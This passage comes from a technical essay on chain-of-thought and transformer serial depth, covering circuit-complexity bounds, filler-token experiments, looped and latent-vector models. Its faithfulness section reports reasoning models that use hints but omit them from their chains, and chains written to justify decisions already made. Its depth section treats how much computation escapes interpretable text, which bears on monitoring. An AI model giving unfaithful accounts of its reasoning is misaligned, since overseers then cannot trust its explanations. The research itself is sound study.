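If constant-depth circuits could solve the word problem of A5 at every length, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. If the two classes differ, every transformer gets some lists wrong when it answers in a single pass, regardless of its training.

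*The Illusion of State* finds the five-object version of this problem inside ordinary tasks such as following a chess game from its moves, evaluating code and tracking entities in a story. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other task in this family can be converted into tracking permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the same algebra to rank test problems about program variables by difficulty. Problems that involve swapping variables are the general, hardest kind, and problems that involve adding fixed amounts to them are a solvable kind.

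### How much does each written token add?

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written tokens can remove the limit. They constructed a transformer that simulates a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and updates its state after each input symbol. An automaton with 60 states can solve the word problem of A5. The transformer writes one state per token. In each pass, attention retrieves the next input symbol and the feed-forward network looks up the new state. After n tokens the model has the final state, and it writes one more token to accept or reject the input.

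The model uses the same weights at every step of this construction, and only the text changes between passes, so the extra power does not require a second mechanism.

They then extend the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a long tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so each token records only what has just changed: the new state, the symbols written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, attention adds up all the past movements, locates the most recent moment when the machine was at the same place, and retrieves what it wrote there. The transformer needs one token per step of the machine. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors:

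TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. The power of chain-of-thought therefore depends on how its length grows with the input:

- **A logarithmic number of tokens** adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which it would help.
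- **A linear number**, in proportion to n, is enough for every finite automaton and so for A5. It is not enough for problems that take much more than n² steps.
- **A polynomial number** is enough for exactly the problems in P.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later tightened the logarithmic case, stating that a transformer with this few tokens cannot leave TC⁰. Li and colleagues explain why. Suppose the tokens are only 0s and 1s and the model writes 2 · log₂n of them. There are then n² possible chains, about a million for an input of length 1,000. A wide circuit can examine all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and use its answer. With a linear number of tokens, there are exponentially many chains, so this no longer works.

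The same bound applies to any chain whose length does not grow with the input. The few lines of reasoning that solve the bat and ball problem may well help a model, but they do not let it solve problems outside TC⁰.

These constructions assume a somewhat idealized transformer. Attention averages equally over the positions that tie for the highest score, the network can normalize just a chosen part of a vector, and numbers have about log(n + t(n)) bits. The Turing machine construction also requires that a token cannot attend to itself. The limits on what chain-of-thought can do hold without these architectural assumptions. The claim that a linear chain adds power to such a transformer also depends on the assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

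Li and colleagues get a similar result with fixed precision by letting the model work through a circuit one gate at a time. To compute "x₂ and not x₁" for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, for example, it first writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. For each new token, attention fetches the values that the gate needs and the feed-forward network computes its output. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore carry out any circuit with T gates, however deep. Li and colleagues describe writing a token back into the input as resetting the depth of that intermediate result to zero.

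At fixed precision, the gain does not depend on any conjecture. One pass stays within AC⁰, so it cannot decide parity on long strings, but a chain of n tokens can. However, this construction allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the position embeddings, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use the same transformer for every length.

A transformer can simulate every Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of this for softmax attention, the kind real models use.

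### How short can the chain be?

A chain of n tokens is enough for A5. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a chain of only √n tokens is not enough for a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each attention head takes its information from the single position with the highest score.

Their proof fixes a small share of the inputs, chosen to attract the attention heads. A head that always attends to a fixed input carries no information about the other inputs. Amiri and colleagues show that every vector in the network then depends on only a few of the inputs that are still free, and that this number does not grow with n. Each written token also depends on only a few free inputs, so fixing those determines the token. If the chain is much shorter than the list, fixing inputs this way can determine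 every token in the chain, and the final answer too, while most inputs are still free. But changing any one rotation in a list changes the product, so the answer must be wrong for some lists.

This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, and it applies to several problems inside TC⁰. Deciding parity, finding the median of a list and computing the middle digit of a product all require a chain at least proportional to the input's length. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, the school method takes about N² tokens, and Amiri and colleagues construct a chain of about N · log N. For every finite automaton, either its problem lies in AC⁰ and a hard-attention transformer needs no chain, or the chain must grow in proportion to the input's length.

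Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on parity with shortened chains, keeping only every k-th running result. The models succeeded for k up to about three. A single pass can therefore replace a few written steps, though not many in these experiments.

Hard attention is weaker than the attention used in real transformers, which can average over many positions. Some formal models of transformers can decide parity without a chain of thought. The lower bounds also concern the worst inputs of each length, not typical ones. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could succeed with much shorter chains that training can find.

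### Extra layers instead of extra tokens

Combining rotations in pairs suggests another solution, which is to let the number of layers grow slowly with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in their 2025 paper that a transformer with 4 · ⌈log₂n⌉ + 5 layers can simulate any finite automaton on an input of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Adding four layers doubles the input length it can handle. The added layers can be copies of the same few, as in a looped transformer.

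Depth is therefore much more efficient than chain-of-thought for this problem, because a layer can combine all the pairs in a list at once, while a written token records only one result. For 1,024 rotations, 45 layers can replace a chain of about 1,000 tokens. Wider vectors or more filler tokens can't substitute for depth, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC⁰ even if the vector size or the number of filler tokens grows as fast as a power of n.

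Merrill and Sabharwal checked these predictions by training small transformers on A5 and measuring the longest list on which each model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, and lists of 100 rotations needed about 16 layers. In models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rotations to that length. The trained models' solutions were about as efficient as the theoretical one.

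The formula also gives the longest list that a model of fixed depth can handle. With 32 layers, a transformer can multiply any list of up to 64 rotations in one pass, and with 80 layers, up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give larger figures, 107 and about 440,000, but these leave out the rounding.

### What do the theorems leave open?

A 32-layer transformer with suitable weights can easily track forty swaps of five cups. If a model of that size fails at this task without chain-of-thought, the TC⁰ bound is not the reason. The bound applies to inputs that grow without limit, and it may not matter until the input is longer than any list a user would type.

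Merrill and Sabharwal point out that only the limits on what a transformer can compute carry over automatically to trained models. The failures of real transformers on parity show that training may miss a solution even when it requires no chain of thought.

The classical bounds also rule out only perfect accuracy. They imply that a single pass gets some long list wrong, but it could still be right 99% of the time. *Ceiling of a Task* extends the argument to average accuracy and shows that for A5 it falls to the level of guessing.

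For a particular model and a problem of ordinary size, one therefore has to measure depth directly or run experiments.

### Measuring the depth of a real model

The limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3 27B is an upper bound on its opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. They count in operations on ordinary numbers instead of bits. An operation that combines two numbers has depth 1, and so does a simple function of one number. Adding k numbers takes log₂k operations in a row, rounded up, because one can add them in pairs. The depth of a network that computes a function f is then:

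Depth(f) = the smallest possible value of (longest path in C), over all circuits C of polynomial size that compute f

Finding the smallest value is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound, and the network itself is such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This adds 2.
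2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds up the results in two rounds and applies the same function. This adds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which contributes 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method gives upper bounds for the whole Gemma 3 family, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
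|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 · log₂T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 · log₂T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 · log₂T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 · log₂T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, 52 of the layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens and add 185 each to the depth. The other ten attend to all T tokens of the text and add 165 + 2 · log₂T each, because attention sums T numbers twice, once to make the weights sum to one and once to mix the values. Reading in the token and producing the output add the remaining 52. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of its size is width.

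Chain-of-thought leaves these figures unchanged, because every written token ends one opaque path and begins another. But it increases the total serial depth. Over a 1,000-token reply, the longest path through the 27B model can be about 1,000 times as long as in a single pass, or more than eleven million operations. If a design fed back vectors that nobody could interpret, that whole path would count as opaque.

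The measure depends on what one counts as a single operation and as an interpretable step. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a variant in 2026 that allows any function of two 32-bit values as one operation. For a standard transformer it comes to roughly

layers × (4 · ⌈log₂(vector size)⌉ + ⌈log₂T⌉ + 17)

which gives Gemma 3 27B a depth of about 5,000, less than half the earlier figure. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that uses chain-of-thought exceeds 17,000, and the depth of these models has grown little in recent years. Their developers have added serial computation mainly by having them write more tokens.

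## What happens when the written reasoning is erased, shuffled or replaced by filler?

If written tokens help because they carry intermediate results, a model should do worse when those results disappear, even if the number of tokens stays the same. Researchers can test this by letting a model finish its chain-of-thought, editing the text, and making the model answer from the edited version. They can delete the chain, cut it short, shuffle it or replace it with a row of dots. Accuracy usually drops, but it is not always clear why. The model may need the missing results, or it may perform poorly because the edited text is unlike anything in its training data.

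### How well can a model do without its chain?

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) start from the best accuracy that any model could have without its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the highest average accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it, where "shallow" means in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits that contains every single forward pass:

ceiling(n) = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)], over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ

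Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is the right answer, and d and s are constants fixed in advance.

For a hand moving around a clock with 60 positions, the ceiling is 1, because a shallow circuit can add up all the moves. For random lists of the 60 rotations in A5, the ceiling falls to 1/60, no better than guessing. If each move can be any of the 120 rearrangements of five cups, the ceiling is again about 1/60, but guessing would give only 1/120. A shallow circuit can count the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps, and whether that count is odd or even determines which half of the 120 contains the answer.

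The ceiling also depends on which inputs are common. If nearly all the lists contain at most three A5 rotations other than the identity, a shallow circuit can pick those out and multiply them, so the ceiling is close to 1. The figures of 1/60 apply only to long enough lists, and they depend on a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains, which they call Necessity, Depth and Locality. Necessity covers any edit that ignores what the model wrote, such as replacing the chain with dots or with a copy of the question. The passes that produced the original chain then have no effect on the answer. All that remains is a shallow step that makes the replacement text and one forward pass that answers from it. Two shallow steps in a row still form a shallow circuit, so:

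accuracy with the chain erased ≤ ceiling

Depth concerns attempts to imitate the chain. Suppose a shallow procedure reads the question and writes something like the model's chain, all in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Its imitation error is the average distance between its chains and the model's, from 0 if it produces every chain with the same probability as the model to 1 if the two never produce the same chain. The theorem states that:

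accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ imitation error

A model that is right on 90% of long A5 lists is about 88 points above the ceiling for shallow procedures, so any shallow imitation of its chains must have an error of at least 0.88. If the error were smaller, a shallow procedure could beat the ceiling by giving the imitated chains to the model. The tokens of such a chain must therefore build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, so no training method can compress the reasoning for this task into a fixed number of tokens.

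Locality concerns the end of the chain, when the model produces its answer in one more pass. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute that answer from the question and the finished chain. This is also true of edited chains, so if a model still answers correctly from a shuffled chain, a single pass must be enough to compute the answer from the question and the shuffled text.

The theorems apply to every transformer, however it was trained, but like the TC⁰ bound, they do not give the length at which a particular model must start to fail.

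### Small transformers on A5

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply random lists of A5 rotations. Some learned to write the running result after each rotation, and these reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, their accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about what guessing gives (0.0167). Accuracy fell just as far in models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

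Other models had to answer in one pass. Training gave them the correct running result at every position in the list to make this as easy as possible to learn. Models with 2 layers stayed at least 90% accurate through about the first 8 rotations, models with 4 layers through about 30, and models with 8 layers through about 110. These limits barely changed when the lists grew longer. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled how many rotations a model could track, which fits the idea that serial depth limited the models.

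In a further experiment, four-layer models were trained to write only every second result, every fourth, and so on. None of them did better than guessing, and only models that wrote one step per rotation solved the task. The theorems don't explain this. A chain with half as many steps still grows with the list, and four layers that can track 30 rotations in one pass have more than enough depth to multiply two at a time. The more likely cause is training, which gives less guidance when it leaves out intermediate results. Models trained only on final answers learned nothing, even about short lists of clock moves.

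A model can fail without its chain even when the task doesn't require one. He and colleagues repeated the experiments on two groups that have 60 elements like A5 but a ceiling of 1. One is the clock with 60 positions. Models trained to write a chain for the clock also fell to guessing when it was erased, although one pass is enough for that task. They had learned to get the answer from the chain and had no other method. Models that never had a chain provide stronger evidence for the serial-computation account, because at length 128 they solved the clock task but failed on A5, as the mathematics predicts.

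### Editing the chains of reasoning models

He and colleagues also gave the three group tasks to Qwen3 models in ordinary language. Each prompt named an object's starting orientation, listed the rotations and included the part of the multiplication table the model needed. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with its own chain and with filler of the same length instead.

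| Task | Ceiling | 4 steps: chain / filler | 8 steps: chain / filler | 16 steps: chain / filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Clock with 60 positions | 1 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Another group with a ceiling of 1 (A4 × Z5) | 1 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

The researchers had expected filler to barely lower accuracy on the last two tasks, but they report that they were wrong. The models seem to step through all three tasks in the same way, without using the shortcuts that the easier groups allow. Even on A5, the circuit bound can't explain the failures at four steps, because a single pass has enough depth for much longer lists. The experiment shows that these models use what they write, but it doesn't show that the tasks require written steps.

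The remaining tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, a harder American school competition. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote their reasoning as usual, and then had to answer immediately from an edited version:

- **Erasing the chain** cost the four models 0.52 to 0.60 in accuracy on MATH-500. On two years of AIME problems it cost Qwen3-32B 0.82 and 0.69.
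- **Keeping only the beginning** helped about as often as the beginning already stated the answer. With half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of one year's AIME problems, and the answer appeared in 38% of the half-chains.
- **Shuffling the sentences** changed accuracy by at most 0.045.
- **Shuffling the tokens** was as harmful as erasing everything, although a third or more of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

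The order of the sentences may still have mattered while the model was writing them, since each could build on the ones before it. Shuffling them afterwards was harmless because the model then only had to find the sentence with the answer. With shuffled tokens, it would have had to put the text back together first. Most of the models that He and colleagues trained further by reinforcement learning showed much the same pattern, including those that received random rewards.

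The mathematics results are hard to interpret because nobody knows how well a model could do on these benchmarks without a chain-of-thought. A large enough network might solve every AIME problem in one pass, or remember the answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of older MATH and AIME problems with no chain-of-thought, and that its success was unrelated to their difficulty, which strongly suggests memorization. Some of the accuracy that remains after the reasoning is erased may therefore come from memory rather than computation. The loss of 0.82 measures how much Qwen3-32B depends on its chain, but not how much serial depth the problems require.

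Another objection is that models don't normally have to answer after an edited chain. He and colleagues formalize this with two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. One answers with the token that appears most often in the chain, so shuffling doesn't affect its accuracy. The other first checks that the chain has its normal form and gives a fixed answer if it doesn't, so after shuffling it does no better than guessing. The shuffled text contains the same information in both cases. We therefore can't conclude anything about the chain from a drop in accuracy alone after shuffling or cutting, but if the model stays accurate, the answer was still available.

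This objection doesn't apply to erasing the chain on long A5 lists, where every transformer must fail without one. It still partly applies to the mathematics benchmarks. The researchers replaced the chains there with filler, random tokens, copies of the question or an empty reasoning block, and the results agreed to within 0.11. An empty block is a common way of turning reasoning off, so if strangeness were the main problem, models should have done much better with it than with random tokens. Still, a model that has learned to copy its answers from the chain might fail after an empty block too.

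The results count against one version of the separate-mechanism reading, which holds that a reasoning block merely switches on deliberation inside the network. When filler of the same length replaced the reasoning in the block, the models still lost most of their accuracy. If a separate mechanism exists, it must store its results in the chain.

### Why filler adds width and not depth

Suppose a model with n layers writes m tokens before it answers. Each token takes a pass through n layers, and the answer takes one more, so the longest chain of dependent steps can run through (m + 1) · n layers. If the m tokens are instead dots, the program can feed them in together with the question because they are fixed in advance, and a single pass through n layers gives the answer. With 60 layers and 100 tokens, the longest chain can run through 6,060 layers with written reasoning and 60 with filler.

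Filler doesn't allow m + n steps, even though each dot can use information from the dots before it, because a result that moves along the row through stored keys and values must also move up the stack of layers. Letting the model decide how many dots to print adds little, because one could run a very long row through the network at once and find the first place where the model would have stopped.

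Filler does add room for parallel work, since each layer also computes something at every dot. The online essay *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares this to making the layers larger, whereas chain-of-thought is like adding layers. Larger layers can help even with problems that look serial to a person. If the second step of a problem has ten possible forms depending on the result of the first, a model can work out all ten alongside the first step and then keep the right one. It may also complete a difficult step in fewer layers by spreading the work over many positions. Both methods can fit more of a problem within the limit of n layers without raising that limit.

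### Which models benefit from filler?

In 2023, experiments with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers couldn't use filler or just hadn't learned to. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three short digit strings in a list add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

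This problem involves a lot of work but few dependent steps. With 12 strings, there are 66 pairs and 220 triples to consider. A row of dots can divide up the work:

1. Each dot adds up one pair of strings.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third string that brings its sum to zero.
3. The position that gives the answer checks whether any dot succeeded.

The model solved 3SUM perfectly with dots, while models without them failed on longer lists even after five times as much training. On a second task of this kind, models with filler reached 94% accuracy. But the models learned to use the dots only if their training data also contained written solutions that divided the work into independent pieces; solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach them this. Filler can't help with long A5 lists, because a transformer with filler remains within TC⁰.

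Later models benefited from filler without any special training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added spaces, dashes and other characters to questions for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy rose the most, by up to 12.4 percentage points. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, roughly the level of guessing.

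In December 2025, Greenblatt tested a range of models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, chosen to avoid the memorization found in the older sets, and required the models to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Dots, dummy Latin text or repeating the question gave about the same improvement. On a separate arithmetic test, filler didn't help GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it solved 91% of the competition problems, a gain of about 45 points, compared with about 6 from filler.

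In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used the logit lens to find where a network computes intermediate values. One task gave DeepSeek V3 a short chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asked for 3da − 79. With filler, the model's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. When it answered directly, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread out along the row of dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

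This is good evidence that filler spreads a single pass over more positions instead of substituting for written steps. Brauer and colleagues also showed that the model uses what it computes at the dots. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact they relied on, one example being the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and copied the stored keys and values for the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer.

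But some gains from filler don't come from extra computation on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 points across 13 leading models. The best kind varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when it had no access to the question, so the model can't have been using it to work on the problem. Another model's accuracy fell from about 90% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because the model wrote long replies instead of short answers. Gains like those of the smallest model in the 2025 study are therefore hard to interpret without looking inside the network.

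*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, published in September 2026, reports the largest gain on competition mathematics. Adding 500 counting tokens raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 12.4 points, from 77.1%. The gain was 2.1 points with 10 tokens and 9.5 with 100, and it levelled off after 500. On a set of hard science questions, 500 tokens added 3.7 points. On a numerical test of scheming, just 10 tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points. On several other tests, the model already got nearly everything right, so there was little room for improvement.

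A gain of this size removes more than half of the model's errors on these problems. It fits the serial-computation account only if the problems need no more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, which is plausible for a strong model. If so, the number of steps in a person's written solution is a poor guide to how many serial steps a problem requires, and part of what a chain-of-thought adds may be parallel computation, especially where filler does nearly as well.

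### Can a chain be useful without being truthful?

For a chain to add serial depth, some of its tokens must carry results that later forward passes use. The text doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. We can test whether it uses the 340 by changing it to 350 and checking whether the answer becomes 418. Now suppose the prompt also contained a note giving the answer as 408. The model might rely on the note and still write out the multiplication. Every line would be correct, but the text would leave out the real reason for the answer.

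Researchers use "faithful" for both of these things. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) proposes a test like the one with 350, because a chain that merely agrees with the answer could be an explanation made up afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer through the chain rather than bypass it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also requires a faithful chain to be complete, meaning that it discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion. The serial-computation account requires the chain to causally affect the answer but doesn't require it to be complete.

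*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) shows that the apparent meaning of a chain can matter very little. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned to write a trace first, recording the steps that a standard search algorithm would take. A third set learned from the same traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace belonged to the wrong maze. On new mazes of the kind used in training, models trained without traces solved 10.0%, those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. Among models trained on another kind of maze, those that learned from swapped traces solved 89%, compared with 56% for those that learned from correct ones. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was a valid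 search.

Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for question answering, where training on wrong traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces. These experiments seriously challenge the view that a chain helps because its reasoning is sound, but they don't show that meaningless traces carry hidden results. In the maze experiment, the swapped traces used in training were unrelated to their mazes, so training didn't push the model to put information about the maze into the trace. The trace may have worked as filler or made training easier. The model also wrote the solution path one move at a time, which added some serial depth even if the trace added none.

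Conversely, a chain of thought may help a model reach its answer and still mislead readers about how it got there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time. Omitting a hint from the text makes it a bad explanation, but the model can still use the calculations the text contains.

Sometimes, though, the chain comes after the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a reasoning model's internal state whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that state, the choice changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain often gave reasons for the new choice. Choosing whether to call a tool may need few dependent steps, so the serial-computation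 account doesn't predict that the chain will contribute much to that choice.

It does predict that the chain will matter more on harder problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports this. On questions that mostly required recall, the final answer was readable from the network's activations near the start of the chain, long before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the answer became readable only gradually. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the early answers in a smaller reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the chain, the researchers could identify the final choice in 29% of cases, hardly better than the 27% they would have got by always naming the most common option. By the end of the chain, they could do so in 92%. How soon a model settles on an answer may therefore depend on the model as well as on the difficulty of the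 question.

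## Can computation inside the network replace written steps?

If written steps help only by adding serial depth, a model should need them less when it gets that depth some other way. Developers have three main ways to let a model take more dependent steps without writing them down. They can build a network with more layers, run some layers several times before the model produces a token, or feed the vector from the top of the network back in at the bottom in place of a written token.

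### Running the same layers again

Adding layers is the simplest method. On lists of A5 rotations, doubling the layers of a small model roughly quadrupled the length it could handle in one pass. But each new layer adds weights that developers have to train and store. A looped transformer avoids this by sending the vectors through the same block of layers several times.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers with no written steps. On sums of 32 numbers, an ordinary 12-layer model was always right, a one-layer model was never right, and a one-layer model that ran its layer 12 times was right 99.6% of the time. It is hard to see where a one-layer network could hold a separate mechanism for deliberation.

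Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The table gives the models' average scores in percent. The last column covers very short reasoning problems, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

| Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Short reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
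| 12 | 12 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, looped twice | 24 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, looped six times | 24 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

On recall, which depends more on how many weights a model has, looping recovers only 37% of the lost score with 12 layers and 52% with four. On the short reasoning problems, the looped models beat an ordinary model of the same depth with two or six times as many layers to train. Saunshi and colleagues do not know why. They also found that accuracy followed a simple curve, where D is the number of layers run and α and β are constants for each type of task:

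accuracy = α · log(D) + β

Each doubling of depth therefore adds a roughly constant number of points, whether the extra layers are new or repeated, although α differs between the two cases.

Saunshi and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought is a kind of loop that adds one token per round. A looped transformer instead updates the vectors at every position in each round, and they prove that T loops can simulate T steps of chain-of-thought.

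A larger test came from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers (P) read the input x, four (R) form the loop, and two (C) produce the output:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

probabilities for the next token = C(sᵣ)

The starting state s₀ is random, and the block receives e again on every loop so that information about the question isn't lost. With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 for r = 32. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can choose it afterwards.

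On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops, or 42.1% under more lenient scoring. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because training rarely used so few loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that always ran the block once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model 9.0%. The extra loops clearly helped, though they required far more computation per token. All these scores come from prompts with eight worked solutions, which lead a model to write out its own steps, so they show that loops can add to chain-of-thought but leave open whether loops can replace it.

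The number of useful loops depends on the task. On a test of everyday situations, accuracy came close to its peak after eight loops, while school mathematics benefited from more. In another experiment, where looping stopped once the model's prediction settled, questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics. So the number of loops before a prediction settles doesn't measure how many dependent steps a problem has.

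*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop delays the next token, and that the memory for stored keys and values normally grows with the number of loops. Unlike written steps, however, loops do not lengthen the text that the model has to process, an advantage that *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) emphasizes. Developers of larger models have so far chosen few loops. According to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a model called Ouro uses four, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

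### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Turning the network's last vector into a single token discards most of what the vector contains. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this step with a method called Coconut, which uses the vector itself as the next input. After several passes that produce no text, the model returns to ordinary tokens and gives its answer.

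The model has to learn to use these passes. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. They then replaced the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, with one or two vectors each until no written steps remained. Without this gradual replacement, the vectors gave no improvement over direct answers.

"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" compared Coconut with models that went through the same training stages but received fixed "pause" tokens, or nothing, in place of the vectors. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

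| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answers, ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Vectors fed back (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, training in stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No extra tokens, training in stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On GSM8K, feeding back the vectors scored ten points higher than using pause tokens, a kind of filler. The serial-computation account predicts this difference, because the vectors add depth whereas pause tokens add width. Coconut recovered about two-thirds of the gain from written steps with six vectors instead of an average of 25 tokens.

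The ProsQA result is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore many paths before choosing one. But models without these vectors did almost as well after the same training, so most of the improvement must come from the training. For this reason, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the pause-token control, which keeps the extra positions and the staged training but removes the feedback. Any pattern that remains cannot be evidence that the feedback matters.

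### How much can models do in a direct answer?

Most leading models already do a good deal of work before they write anything. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how much in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by comparing models' direct answers with the time people need for the same tasks. The people could use a calculator, pencil and paper. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on Think Fast, a suite of 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge and other areas.

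For each model, they fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. Their curve is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

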